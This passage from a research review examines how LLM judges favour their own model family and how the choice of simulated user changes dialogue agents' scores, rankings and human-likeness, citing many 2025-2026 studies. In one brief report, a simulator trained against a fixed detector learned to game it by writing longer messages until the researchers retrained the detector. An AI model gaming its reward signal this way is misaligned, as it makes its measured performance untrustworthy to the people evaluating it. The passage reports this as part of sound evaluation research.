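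A judge can also favour models trained on its outputs. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found this bias towards such "student" models, especially smaller ones. The bias was hard to detect, particularly on subjective questions. This matters for dialogue agents because developers often train small models on conversations written by large ones. A GPT judge may score a Llama agent too highly if the agent was trained on GPT-written data, and the tester couldn't tell this from the model names.

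### What happens to the ranking of dialogue agents

If every agent under test uses the same model to write its replies, self-preference mostly raises all the scores together. In the main PPDPP experiments, GPT-3.5 both wrote the sentences for the planning methods and judged the results, so the success rates may be inflated, but the comparison between planners is less affected. The risk of a biased comparison is greater when the agents use different models and one of those models is related to the judge.

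In the earlier leniency example, an agent with a true success rate of 50% scored 55% because the judge passed 10% of its failures. A rival with a true success rate of 45% would overtake it if the judge passed more than about 18% of the rival's failures. To reverse the ranking, the judge's bias would therefore have to make it pass the rival's failures about 1.8 times as often as the first agent's. Pombal and colleagues measured roughly this ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming tests, but nobody has measured it for emotional-support dialogues.

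Judges' preference for their own outputs usually doesn't hide large differences between agents. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested seven agents on simulated customer complaints and had four judges score the same conversations. After adjustment for the judges' different scales, each judge favoured its own model family most. The bonus was 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger judges were less biased here, contrary to the trend among the Qwen2.5 models. All four judges, including DeepSeek, still ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek second. Their rankings differed only in the order of two agents further down.

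Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, compared judges with database checks in simulated customer service. Relative to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 gave Claude agents an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that gap could come from GPT-5.5 favouring OpenAI's agents, because the comparison only shows the difference between the two judges. The two judges' rankings of 25 agent configurations still correlated at 0.92. The Opus judge almost never preferred the worse agent when the true success rates were far apart, but it did so in 31% of pairs less than 10 percentage points apart. Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 39% of these close pairs. But a small bonus can decide the result for a close pair, and developers choosing between two good agents are usually comparing a close pair.

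A test in *Claw-Eval* (2026) is unusually close to the proposal to give a stronger model both roles. It replaced the simulated user and the judge together and reran every conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent passed in all three attempts:

| Simulated user and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
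| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 34.2 | 47.4 |

Claude came first each time, but GPT-5.4 moved from third to second when it evaluated itself. Its score was 13 points lower than under Claude's evaluation, while the other two models' scores were 25 points lower on average. Gemini did not benefit from evaluating itself, as its score fell slightly more than the others' did. All the scores are multiples of 1/38, so there were probably only 38 tasks, and Claude's lead of 2.6 points in two of the rows amounts to one task. The result is weak evidence about bias, but it shows that the choice of evaluator can change which model comes second.

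### Why upgrading the judge can create an overlap

An older judge often comes from a different model family than the agents people want to test. In LDPP, the agent was a small Qwen model and the judge was GPT-3.5. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the newest Qwen would probably make the judge more accurate, but the judge and agent would then come from the same family. The strongest models come from a few families, and developers build agents with models from those same families. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns against using a biased judge on the assumption that high capability makes it objective.

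Avoiding the overlap is difficult when many models are compared. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the simulated user, the judge and the agent to come from different families, but its main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro as both user and judge, and two of the 17 agents were Gemini models. As a check, the paper replaced the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also one of the agents.

Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of self-preference. In Ansari and colleagues' panel of eight, the 2.94-place bonus GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself improved its average rank by only 0.37 places. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote across five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. If the judges are rotated, as in CyclicJudge, each agent still receives some verdicts from its own family. If the tester drops only those verdicts, different agents face different panels, and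 the judges' offsets no longer cancel.

When comparing two agents, the tester can instead use only judges unrelated to either. For example, the same Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen judges could score both a Claude agent and a GPT agent. Bodhwani and colleagues also recommend using an unrelated judge to set the pass mark, because a related judge's bonus can lift an agent over a fixed threshold even when the ranking is right. If the strongest model is related to one of the agents, a slightly weaker unrelated model may well be the better judge.

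## How does the score change when only the simulated user changes?

*Claw-Eval* replaced the simulated user and the judge together, so its results can't show which replacement changed the scores. A cleaner experiment changes only the model that plays the user and keeps the same agents and scoring, ideally with a program as the scorer. In several such experiments from 2026, a stronger simulated user did not always lower the scores.

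### Lower scores on a phone, higher scores in a shop

In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE), Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that watch what someone does on a phone and offer help before being asked. For example, an assistant might see a half-finished shopping list and a roommate's message about soap, and offer to add soap to the list. The simulated user moves through the apps screen by screen and can accept the offer, reject it, or ignore it and look for more information. If the user accepts, the assistant does the task. Success depends on whether the apps end up in the right state.

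The researchers paired four assistants with three simulated users on 50 scenarios, with four runs of each. The table shows success rates in per cent and, in brackets, the percentage of proposals that the user accepted.

| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.5 (79.8) | 26.0 (49.5) | 36.5 (80.0) |
| GPT-5 | 37.0 (70.7) | 25.0 (34.7) | 36.5 (77.0) |
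| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0 (68.0) | 26.0 (32.9) | 44.5 (74.6) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0 (61.6) | 13.5 (23.9) | 11.5 (76.4) |

Every assistant did worse with Claude as the simulated user than with GPT-5-mini, and the Claude assistant's success rate fell by almost 20 points. This is the best evidence that a stronger simulated user gives lower scores. But capability alone doesn't determine the score. Qwen 3 4B was by far the weakest user, yet the four assistants' average success rate was 32% with it, against 34% with GPT-5-mini. Qwen accepted proposals readily, including 76% of those from the assistant built on the same model, although that assistant completed only 11.5% of the scenarios.

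Claude's strictness may come partly from following instructions well, since every simulated user was instructed to reject vague proposals. Claude may also seem strict partly because it runs out of turns before deciding. When GPT-5-mini played the user, it looked for more information after about 18% of the Claude assistant's proposals, and in two-thirds of those cases the ten-turn limit ended the test before it had decided. A more thorough user would presumably reach that limit more often. Nathani and colleagues give this breakdown only for GPT-5-mini.

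The strict user was also worse at separating the best assistants by success rate. With GPT-5-mini as the user, Claude led GPT-5 by 8.5 points, but with Claude as the user, the top three assistants were within one point of each other.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, got the opposite result in customer service. They used the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, in which a customer asks an agent to, for example, exchange a keyboard or cancel an order. A conversation succeeds if the shop's database ends up in exactly the expected state and the agent's messages contain the required information. GPT-4o was always the agent. Its success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had lowered the phone assistants' scores by up to 20 points.

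The difference of almost 9 points between the two Claude versions is probably not noise, although it rests on three runs of each, with standard deviations of about 3.5 points. It may be due to training data rather than capability. τ-bench came out in June 2024, so the newer model may have been trained on the tasks, and a simulated customer that has learned the expected solution can steer the agent towards it. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate the two explanations. Sonnet 3.7 is generally stronger than GPT-4o, but using it as the simulated user gave no higher a score.

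### The same shop with human customers

Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customer in 18 of the 115 tasks. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, about 5 points below its 50.0% success rate with a GPT-4o user on the same tasks. The simulated rate is exactly 50.0% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They had run all 115 five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, and they picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from zero to five successes in the five runs. The 67.8% for the GPT-4o user covers all 115 tasks, so comparing it with the 45.2% would overstate the gap as more than 20 points.

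The small overall gap hides larger ones at particular levels. To measure them, the researchers adapted a statistic called expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\left|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The result was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded in three out of five runs with the simulated user, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. These errors go in opposite directions, so they mostly cancel in the average.

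Part of the 15.1 probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the "0%" group were there by chance. Even with the same simulated user, those tasks would probably have scored above zero in a second set of runs. Repeating the simulated runs would show how much of the error remains.

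The agent's success rate with human users also depends on who they are. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated rate can match both. All the participants were acting out written tasks rather than returning things they had bought.

### When the order of the agents changes

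A strict simulated user would do little harm to comparisons if it lowered every agent's score by the same amount. Nathani and colleagues conclude that the relative order of their assistants holds across all three users. The top two places do stay the same when the assistants are ranked by accepted proposals, but the ranking by success changes. Gemini 3 Flash is third on success with GPT-5-mini as the user and first, by 8 points, with Qwen.

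The order also changed in a test of programming agents. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, took 75 programming tasks with full written requirements and gave the requirements to a simulated user instead. The user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals the rest a little at a time. The original tasks' tests and marking criteria decide whether the final code is right. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

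| Agent | Claude Opus 4.7 as user | GPT-5.5 as user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.8 by 19 tasks to 17 with one simulated user and loses by 18 to 23 with the other. Chance could easily explain a reversal that small, but a tester who had used only one of the simulated users would not have known that the order could reverse.

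When working with the GPT-5.5 agent, the GPT-5.5 user ran about 120 commands per task to inspect the code and exchanged nearly twice as many messages with the agent as the Opus 4.7 user, which ran 24 commands. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that this thoroughness can raise scores because the agent ends up with a more complete set of requirements. Kimi K2.6's results fit that explanation, since it usually submitted its work after the first correction, before either user could add much, and it scored the same with both. About 12% of the causes of failure identified in the researchers' labelling were requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, so some failures counted against the agent were caused by the user.

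Neither of the top two agents did best with a user from its own family, so the self-preference found in judges doesn't obviously carry over to simulated users. The phone test is less clear. Nathani and colleagues report no bias towards the same model, since all three users accepted the Claude assistant's proposals most often. But the Claude assistant's lead over GPT-5 in accepted proposals was 15 points when Claude played the user, 9 when GPT-5-mini did and 3 when Qwen did. Claude could have a mild preference for its own proposals, or it may be better at recognising good ones.

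### The same persona played by different models

Different models playing the same user can vary a lot in strictness. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, studied sales calls in which an agent tries to persuade a restaurant owner to join a paid promotion on a food-delivery platform. Each simulated owner has hidden worries, such as money, and conditions under which the agent can resolve them. The researchers gave six models identical personas. DeepSeek-V3.2 was "exceptionally strict" and accepted almost no offers from agents built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B without further training. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the owner, the same agents succeeded in 20.2% and 26.2% of calls.

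It would be hard to attribute this to capability. As the sales agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 persuaded 39.5% of owners and Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 50.8%, although Claude was talking to a copy of itself. The experiment also holds less fixed than the others do, because the simulated owner's decision is the outcome and replacing the user therefore replaces the scorer. Changing the user affected comparisons between agents less than it affected the absolute rates. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained agents beat the untrained ones with all six users, by about 14 or 15 points on average.

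Weaker models were the harsher simulated users in a study of emotional support. For *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients, then built a simulated help-seeker that similarly gives short answers, rejects suggestions, withholds information and has an unstable mood. Five models played this role opposite SoulChat2.0, a Chinese emotional-support model, and Qwen3-Max judged every conversation on five-point scales.

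| Model playing the help-seeker | Helpfulness | Mood improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.96 | 1.60 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The two small models at the bottom of the list gave the lowest scores, but they should have given the highest if weak models made lenient users. Yang and colleagues read the conversations and found that these models struggled to keep track of a long exchange or to respond to how good the support was. A simulated patient who stays miserable whatever the therapist writes will produce low scores that contain no information about the therapist. The strictest simulated user on this list was therefore one of the worst choices for testing.

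### The same model under different instructions

Instructions can change the scores far more than the choice of model does. For their main test, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 play two kinds of help-seeker. The average one received only a personal profile and a problem, while the worst-case one also received the difficult habits. The same judge scored 17 support systems with both. Here are five of them on two of the scales:

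| Support system | Mood improvement, average | Mood improvement, worst case | Adapting strategy, average | Adapting strategy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.88 | 1.52 | 5.00 | 3.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.98 | 1.38 | 5.00 | 2.40 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 4.94 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o | 3.42 | 1.08 | 3.52 | 1.46 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 3.24 | 1.02 | 3.78 | 1.22 |

The worst-case help-seeker separated the top three systems on the strategy scale, where all three had perfect scores with the average help-seeker. On mood improvement, it mostly lowered every system's score to near the bottom of the scale, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and SoulChat2.0 shrank from 1.6 points to half a point.

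The simulator's design caused part of that fall. At each turn, there is a 30% chance that the simulator makes the help-seeker's mood worse regardless of what the supporter has just written, and the chance of avoiding this over ten turns is about 3%. When the researchers switched on only the unstable mood, SoulChat2.0's score for mood improvement fell from 3.24 to 1.10, which was almost the whole drop. Withholding information by itself lowered the score only to 2.92. The judge is also a weak point, since its scores across eight systems correlated with the counsellors' at only 0.09 on mood improvement and 0.23 on helpfulness. Yang and colleagues attribute the low correlation on mood improvement to the judge having scored nearly every system at the bottom of the scale.

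Milder changes of instruction have smaller effects, but they can still matter as much as a change of model. Raghavendra and colleagues had Opus 4.7 play two users, one neutral and one modelled on senior programmers who write tersely and fuss over details. Four of the five agents scored 3 to 7 points lower with the fussy user. In the retail test, Seshadri and colleagues told the GPT-4o customer to use "please" and "thank you" sparingly. Success on the 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the tasks moved to a different difficulty level, though with five runs per task some would have moved anyway.

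Training can also make a simulated user more difficult for the agent. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* introduces MASP, a method that trains an agent and its simulated user against each other. For persuasion and emotional support, the paper's "soft" user imitates people in recorded conversations, and its "hard" user is trained further, with rewards for holding back the agent's progress. GPT-3.5 judges success with both users. The figures below are success rates in per cent for three agents, all of which use a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

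| Agent | Persuasion, soft user | Persuasion, hard user | Emotional support, soft user | Emotional support, hard user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASP | 85.9 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Planner without self-play training | 67.7 | 61.6 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| Imitation of human dialogues only | 61.6 | 57.6 | 46.7 | 39.0 |

In persuasion, the hard user lowers every score. The paper also reports how many successes came from simulated donors who behaved rationally, meaning that they gave in only when the agent offered a reason to. MASP had 85 successes with the soft user, of which 55 met that standard, and 78 with the hard user, of which 56 did. The drop in successes therefore came entirely from donors who gave in without a good reason, which is what a tester would want from a harder user.

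In emotional support, the two better agents did no worse with the hard user, but their scores of 99% and 100% left almost no room to show a difference. A dialogue could pass if the patient only felt better. In one run with a smaller MASP agent, that was the case for 194 of the 195 successes, and only one patient's problem was solved. The weakest agent in the table, which wasn't near the ceiling, lost almost 8 points with the hard user. The two better agents' scores therefore can't show that making patients harder has no effect.

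Training a simulated user to resist does not always work either. In bargaining, the seller trained against the agent more often accepted deals that favoured the buyer than the seller that only imitated people did, so the paper labels the imitating seller "hard" and the trained one "soft".

### Does a capable user help with information and resist persuasion?

One possible explanation could reconcile the phone and shop results, though none of these studies set out to test it. A customer returning a keyboard has no reason to resist the agent, but the conversation fails if the customer gives a wrong detail or forgets a request. A more capable simulated user should make fewer of these mistakes, which would raise the score. But when the agent needs the user's consent, a more capable user should notice more problems with a proposal, which would lower the score.

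The half about information has decent support. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated customer. The user was the source of 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulated customer, so how precisely a user carries out the task matters. The requirements that went missing in the programming tasks also support this. The results for the small Qwen user on the phone may as well, since it accepted as many of the Claude assistant's proposals as GPT-5-mini did, but the assistant still succeeded less often with Qwen.

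The half about resistance has less support. Claude's behaviour on the phone fits it, but DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour in the sales calls fits only if DeepSeek-V3.2 is a more capable user than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 8-billion-parameter help-seekers contradict it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user in three of these studies, and was the strictest user on the phone, the most helpful in the shop, and much more accepting than DeepSeek-V3.2 in the sales calls. Its strictness evidently depends on the task and on the users it is compared with.

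It may be more accurate to make the weaker claim that more capable models follow their instructions more faithfully. The instructions in the phone test told the simulated user to be strict, and those in the shop test listed exactly what the customer wanted. Raghavendra and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.5 kept to the fussy persona better than Opus 4.7 did. If this is right, the effect of a stronger simulated user is hard to predict in tests like Deng and colleagues', where the instructions didn't specify how hard the patient should be to comfort. A stronger model would have to rely on its own idea of a patient, who could be easier or harder to comfort than GPT-3.5's.

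One could test either version by running the same agents with the same two user models on a retail task and a bargaining task, with a program checking the database and the agreed price. If greater capability makes a simulated user better at handling information and harder to persuade, the stronger user should raise the retail success rate and make the agent pay more for the mattress. Running the bargaining task with and without an instruction to hold out for a good price would show how much of the resistance comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

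## Do more capable models imitate human users better?

A simulated user can be strict or easygoing without resembling a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows two conversations for the same customer-service task, returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer typed only those and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o, in the same role, gave both in full sentences, added that it couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

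These customers differ in style and in the order in which they disclose information. Both are part of simulator fidelity, which is how closely a simulated user's behaviour and results match those of people. Fidelity also covers how the user reacts to the agent's mistakes and how often the agent succeeds. A simulator can do well on some of these and badly on others. A simulated customer that writes like a person might still accept a refund to the wrong card. A simulated success rate can also match the human one only because errors on different tasks cancel, as partly happened in Seshadri and colleagues' retail test. A tester who only wants to predict success rates can tolerate stilted prose, but a customer who supplies every detail before the agent asks is a more serious problem.

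### Why a good assistant can be a poor user

Developers train chat models to write complete, well-organised and agreeable replies, but people asking for help often type as little as they can, leave out details and phrase things confusingly. Naous, Laban and colleagues (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025) tested whether a prompt can override this training. They prompted each model to play a user, spread its request over several turns, avoid being wordy and make the occasional typo.

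In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A person who needed the answer couldn't supply it, but GPT-4o offered one in 61% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, did so in 20%. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-4o-mini. Being diverted this way matters most in persuasion and bargaining, where the simulated user is supposed to keep to its own goal.

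In six tests by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o simulated users better than GPT-4o-mini on three (variety of opening messages, use of its own words, and naturalness) and worse on the other three. Greater capability didn't consistently help or hurt, so the results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators.

### 451 people and 31 simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran the largest comparison of simulated users with people. They recruited 451 participants to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks set in a shop and an airline. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task. The agent that served them, GPT-5.2, then served 31 simulated users on the same tasks.

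The study combines six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them compare conversational habits: style, how the customer gives information, how it handles clarification, and how it reacts to errors. For each habit, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,\min(M, H)}{M + H}\times 100$$

where $M$ is the model's rate and $H$ the human rate. People wrote such short messages in 29.0% of their turns and GPT-4o in 1.0%, which gives a score of 2 / 30 × 100 = 6.7. The fifth score comes from Seshadri and colleagues' calibration error, the gap between human and simulated success rates at each difficulty level. The sixth measures how closely the model's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers.

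When the researchers compared groups of people with each other, the index was 92.7. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The table shows some of the other simulated users, with the older or smaller models first in each family.

| Simulated user | Index | Reaction to errors | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 59.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 72.4 | 9.6 |
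| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 88.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.8 | 56.9 | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0 | 59.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 | 44.9 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 76.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 45.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.5 | 74.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 71.1 | 56.3 | 11.7 |

Fidelity clearly rose with general capability only in the GPT family, and most of that rise came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. This supports replacing GPT-3.5 as the simulated user, but gives little reason to expect a further gain from the newest model. Claude Opus 4 scored below GPT-3.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

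Even the improvement over GPT-3.5 is less certain than it looks, because nearly half of GPT-4o's lead comes from GPT-3.5's calibration error of 33.9 points. That error was only 10.5 points when the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, although the human conversations used for comparison still came from the GPT-5.2 agent.

The index also weights cosmetic and consequential habits similarly. The style score counts dashes, and the error-reaction score counts emotional or accusing words anywhere in the conversation, even if the agent has made no error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low index comes entirely from its conversational habits, since its calibration error is slightly smaller than Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest calibration error of all 31 models, 8.1 points, but an index of only 60.3. A tester who wants to predict an agent's success rate could reject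 a good simulator because of its low index.

The success rates support the worry that simulated users are too lenient. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to an "easy mode" in which the simulated customer volunteers information and stays cooperative when the agent makes a mistake.

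Telling the model to be more difficult did not solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. A better prompt might still work, but correcting one behavior can make another less realistic.

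The survey results only partly support the idea that model judges are lenient. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher on human-likeness by 55% of the scale and higher overall by 18% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed.

People also often disagreed with the automated database check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The participants weren't necessarily right, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record. But a database check evidently can't replace the user's own view of the conversation.

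### Models trained on what users write

Naous and colleagues trained models to play users instead of prompting assistants to do it. They had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted in about 384,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained Llama models to predict the user's next message, and when the user would stop, from that summary and the conversation so far. The training worked better when it started from models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

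The larger of these models, UserLM-8b, with 8 billion parameters, answered its own multiple-choice question in only 6% of cases. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, gave its messages an average human-likeness score of 80%, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8b also beat the 1-billion-parameter version on all six tests, so size did help when the model was trained to act as a user.

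The researchers then used three simulated users to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user, 73.2% with GPT-4o-mini, and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues consider the lowest score the most realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so we can't tell which score is closest to what GPT-4o would get with human users. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the task information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands of its own, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. Some of the 17-point drop may therefore come from UserLM-8b's mistakes rather than from a more realistic way of asking.

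UserLM-8b's performance on τ-bench strengthens that suspicion. Its index there was 62.0, about the same as GPT-3.5's, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It was trained on open-ended chat, where users have loose aims, whereas τ-bench gives the customer a precise role with order details and conditions. The agent succeeded less often with each of the study's four specialised simulators than with human users, where its success rate was 63.6%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' poor instruction following, so a low agent success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic.

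*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off between conveying the task and sounding natural on 2,000 tasks. Prompted assistants conveyed most of what the task required but sounded artificial. The most natural of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, fooled at least one of three detectors in only 10.2% of conversations. Most models trained on users' messages sounded more natural but left out more of the task.

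Their own model, UserLM-2.0, also has 8 billion parameters. After learning from users' messages, it received rewards for conveying the task and for fooling a detector. The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps, because the simulator soon learned to write much longer messages in fewer turns when the detector stayed fixed. UserLM-2.0 conveyed 88.0% of the required information and passed the naturalness test 71.8% of the time. It produced conversations that were both natural and sufficiently complete for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the strongest earlier user simulator. Two of the three detectors in the naturalness test were the same type of model as the one it had trained against, which probably raised its score. Fooling a detector also doesn't show that an agent would succeed as often with UserLM-2.0 as with people.

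General capability helps even less when the model has to imitate a particular person. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's past messages and asked for that person's next one, either in a conversation with a chatbot or on Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, compared each result with the real message. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B scored little better than Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3.5-397B has about 50 times as many parameters. Their replies tended to be long and heavily hedged. GPT-5 did cover more of the content of the real Reddit comments, so its weakness was more in imitating a person's style than in predicting what they would say.

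Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it when a judge mistook its message for the real one. Human evaluators picked the trained model's message over the real one in 57% of chat cases and 50% of Reddit cases, where guessing would give 50%. The human test didn't include GPT-5, so the finding about large models depends on Claude's judgement, though Claude was at least as good as the human evaluators at spotting the real message in most conditions. The test covers only single messages, so it can't show whether a simulated person would give in to an argument at the same point as the real one.

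### Six simulated users on 351 real sessions

Another test of a simulator is whether it ranks agents as real users do. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues made this comparison in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), using 351 sessions in which people had worked with agents on web apps, games, images and similar products. Each simulated user started from the real user's opening request and worked with a new agent, whose replies and files could differ from those in the original session.

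The study scores each simulator from 0 to 100 on three things: how well its reactions reproduce real users' ranking of nine agents, how closely its behaviour matches that of real users as a group, and how faithfully it keeps to the goals, requirements and manner of the individual it plays. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so one weak score lowers it sharply. Three of the simulators use the study's own design, which gives the model a detailed profile of the user.

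| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Match with users as a group | Match with the individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile design, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena design, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile design, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile design, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench design, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

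Sonnet 5 leads overall by one point, but the GPT-5-mini design ranked the agents best, which matters most for choosing between them. Its rank correlation with the real users' ranking was 0.67, compared with 0.44 for Sonnet 5. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the GPT-5-mini design ordered 30 pairs correctly and Sonnet 5 ordered 26. That difference is modest, and the two simulators differ in design as well as model. Still, the result shows that an older, smaller model in a good design can match or beat a newer one.

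The real users' ranking also depends partly on a model's judgment. It comes from about 1,000 separate sessions per agent, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each user's reactions as acceptance, correction, rejection and so on. The same model labelled the simulated users' reactions.

Some of the printed conversations suggest why a capable model can be bad at ranking agents. In one, the simulated user asked for a channel package that included a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files, and the other gave only instructions for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its feedback can't be used to rank one agent above the other.

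A capable model may also show more expertise than the users it imitates. In a session about an overlay for a video game, the real user complained that the colours weren't updating. Terra, in the same role, identified the programming mistake and specified function calls to fix it. Across the sessions, its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did. A simulated user that does part of the debugging presumably helps weak agents more than strong ones, which would narrow the differences the test is supposed to measure.

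MIMESIS-9B came last in this comparison. Its developers trained it on human conversations, people's accounts of why they sent a message, and 13 awkward habits, such as hiding the criteria they use to judge an answer. However, its own paper, *MIMESIS*, reports that it scored 94.0 on RealUserSim, a test of how closely simulated conversations follow human ones, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

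The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a simulator can behave like users in general and still be a poor substitute for a particular user who is checking a particular file. MIMESIS-9B matched users as a group better than Terra and Luna did, but lost most of its points on individual users and on ranking agents. It received only a goal and the agent's text, while the profile design could also inspect the files the agent had produced.

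*MIMESIS* reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users simulated by three frontier models. The human figure is identical to the one Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If it is the same measurement, part of the gap of about 20 points may exist because GPT-5.5 is a stronger agent than GPT-5.2, and a simulator that brings GPT-5.5's success rate close to 63.6% may be more difficult than real users.

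### Simulated users as training partners

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by their effect on the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B prompted to play a user, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages. In the final test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, comparing the replies of two assistants at each turn.

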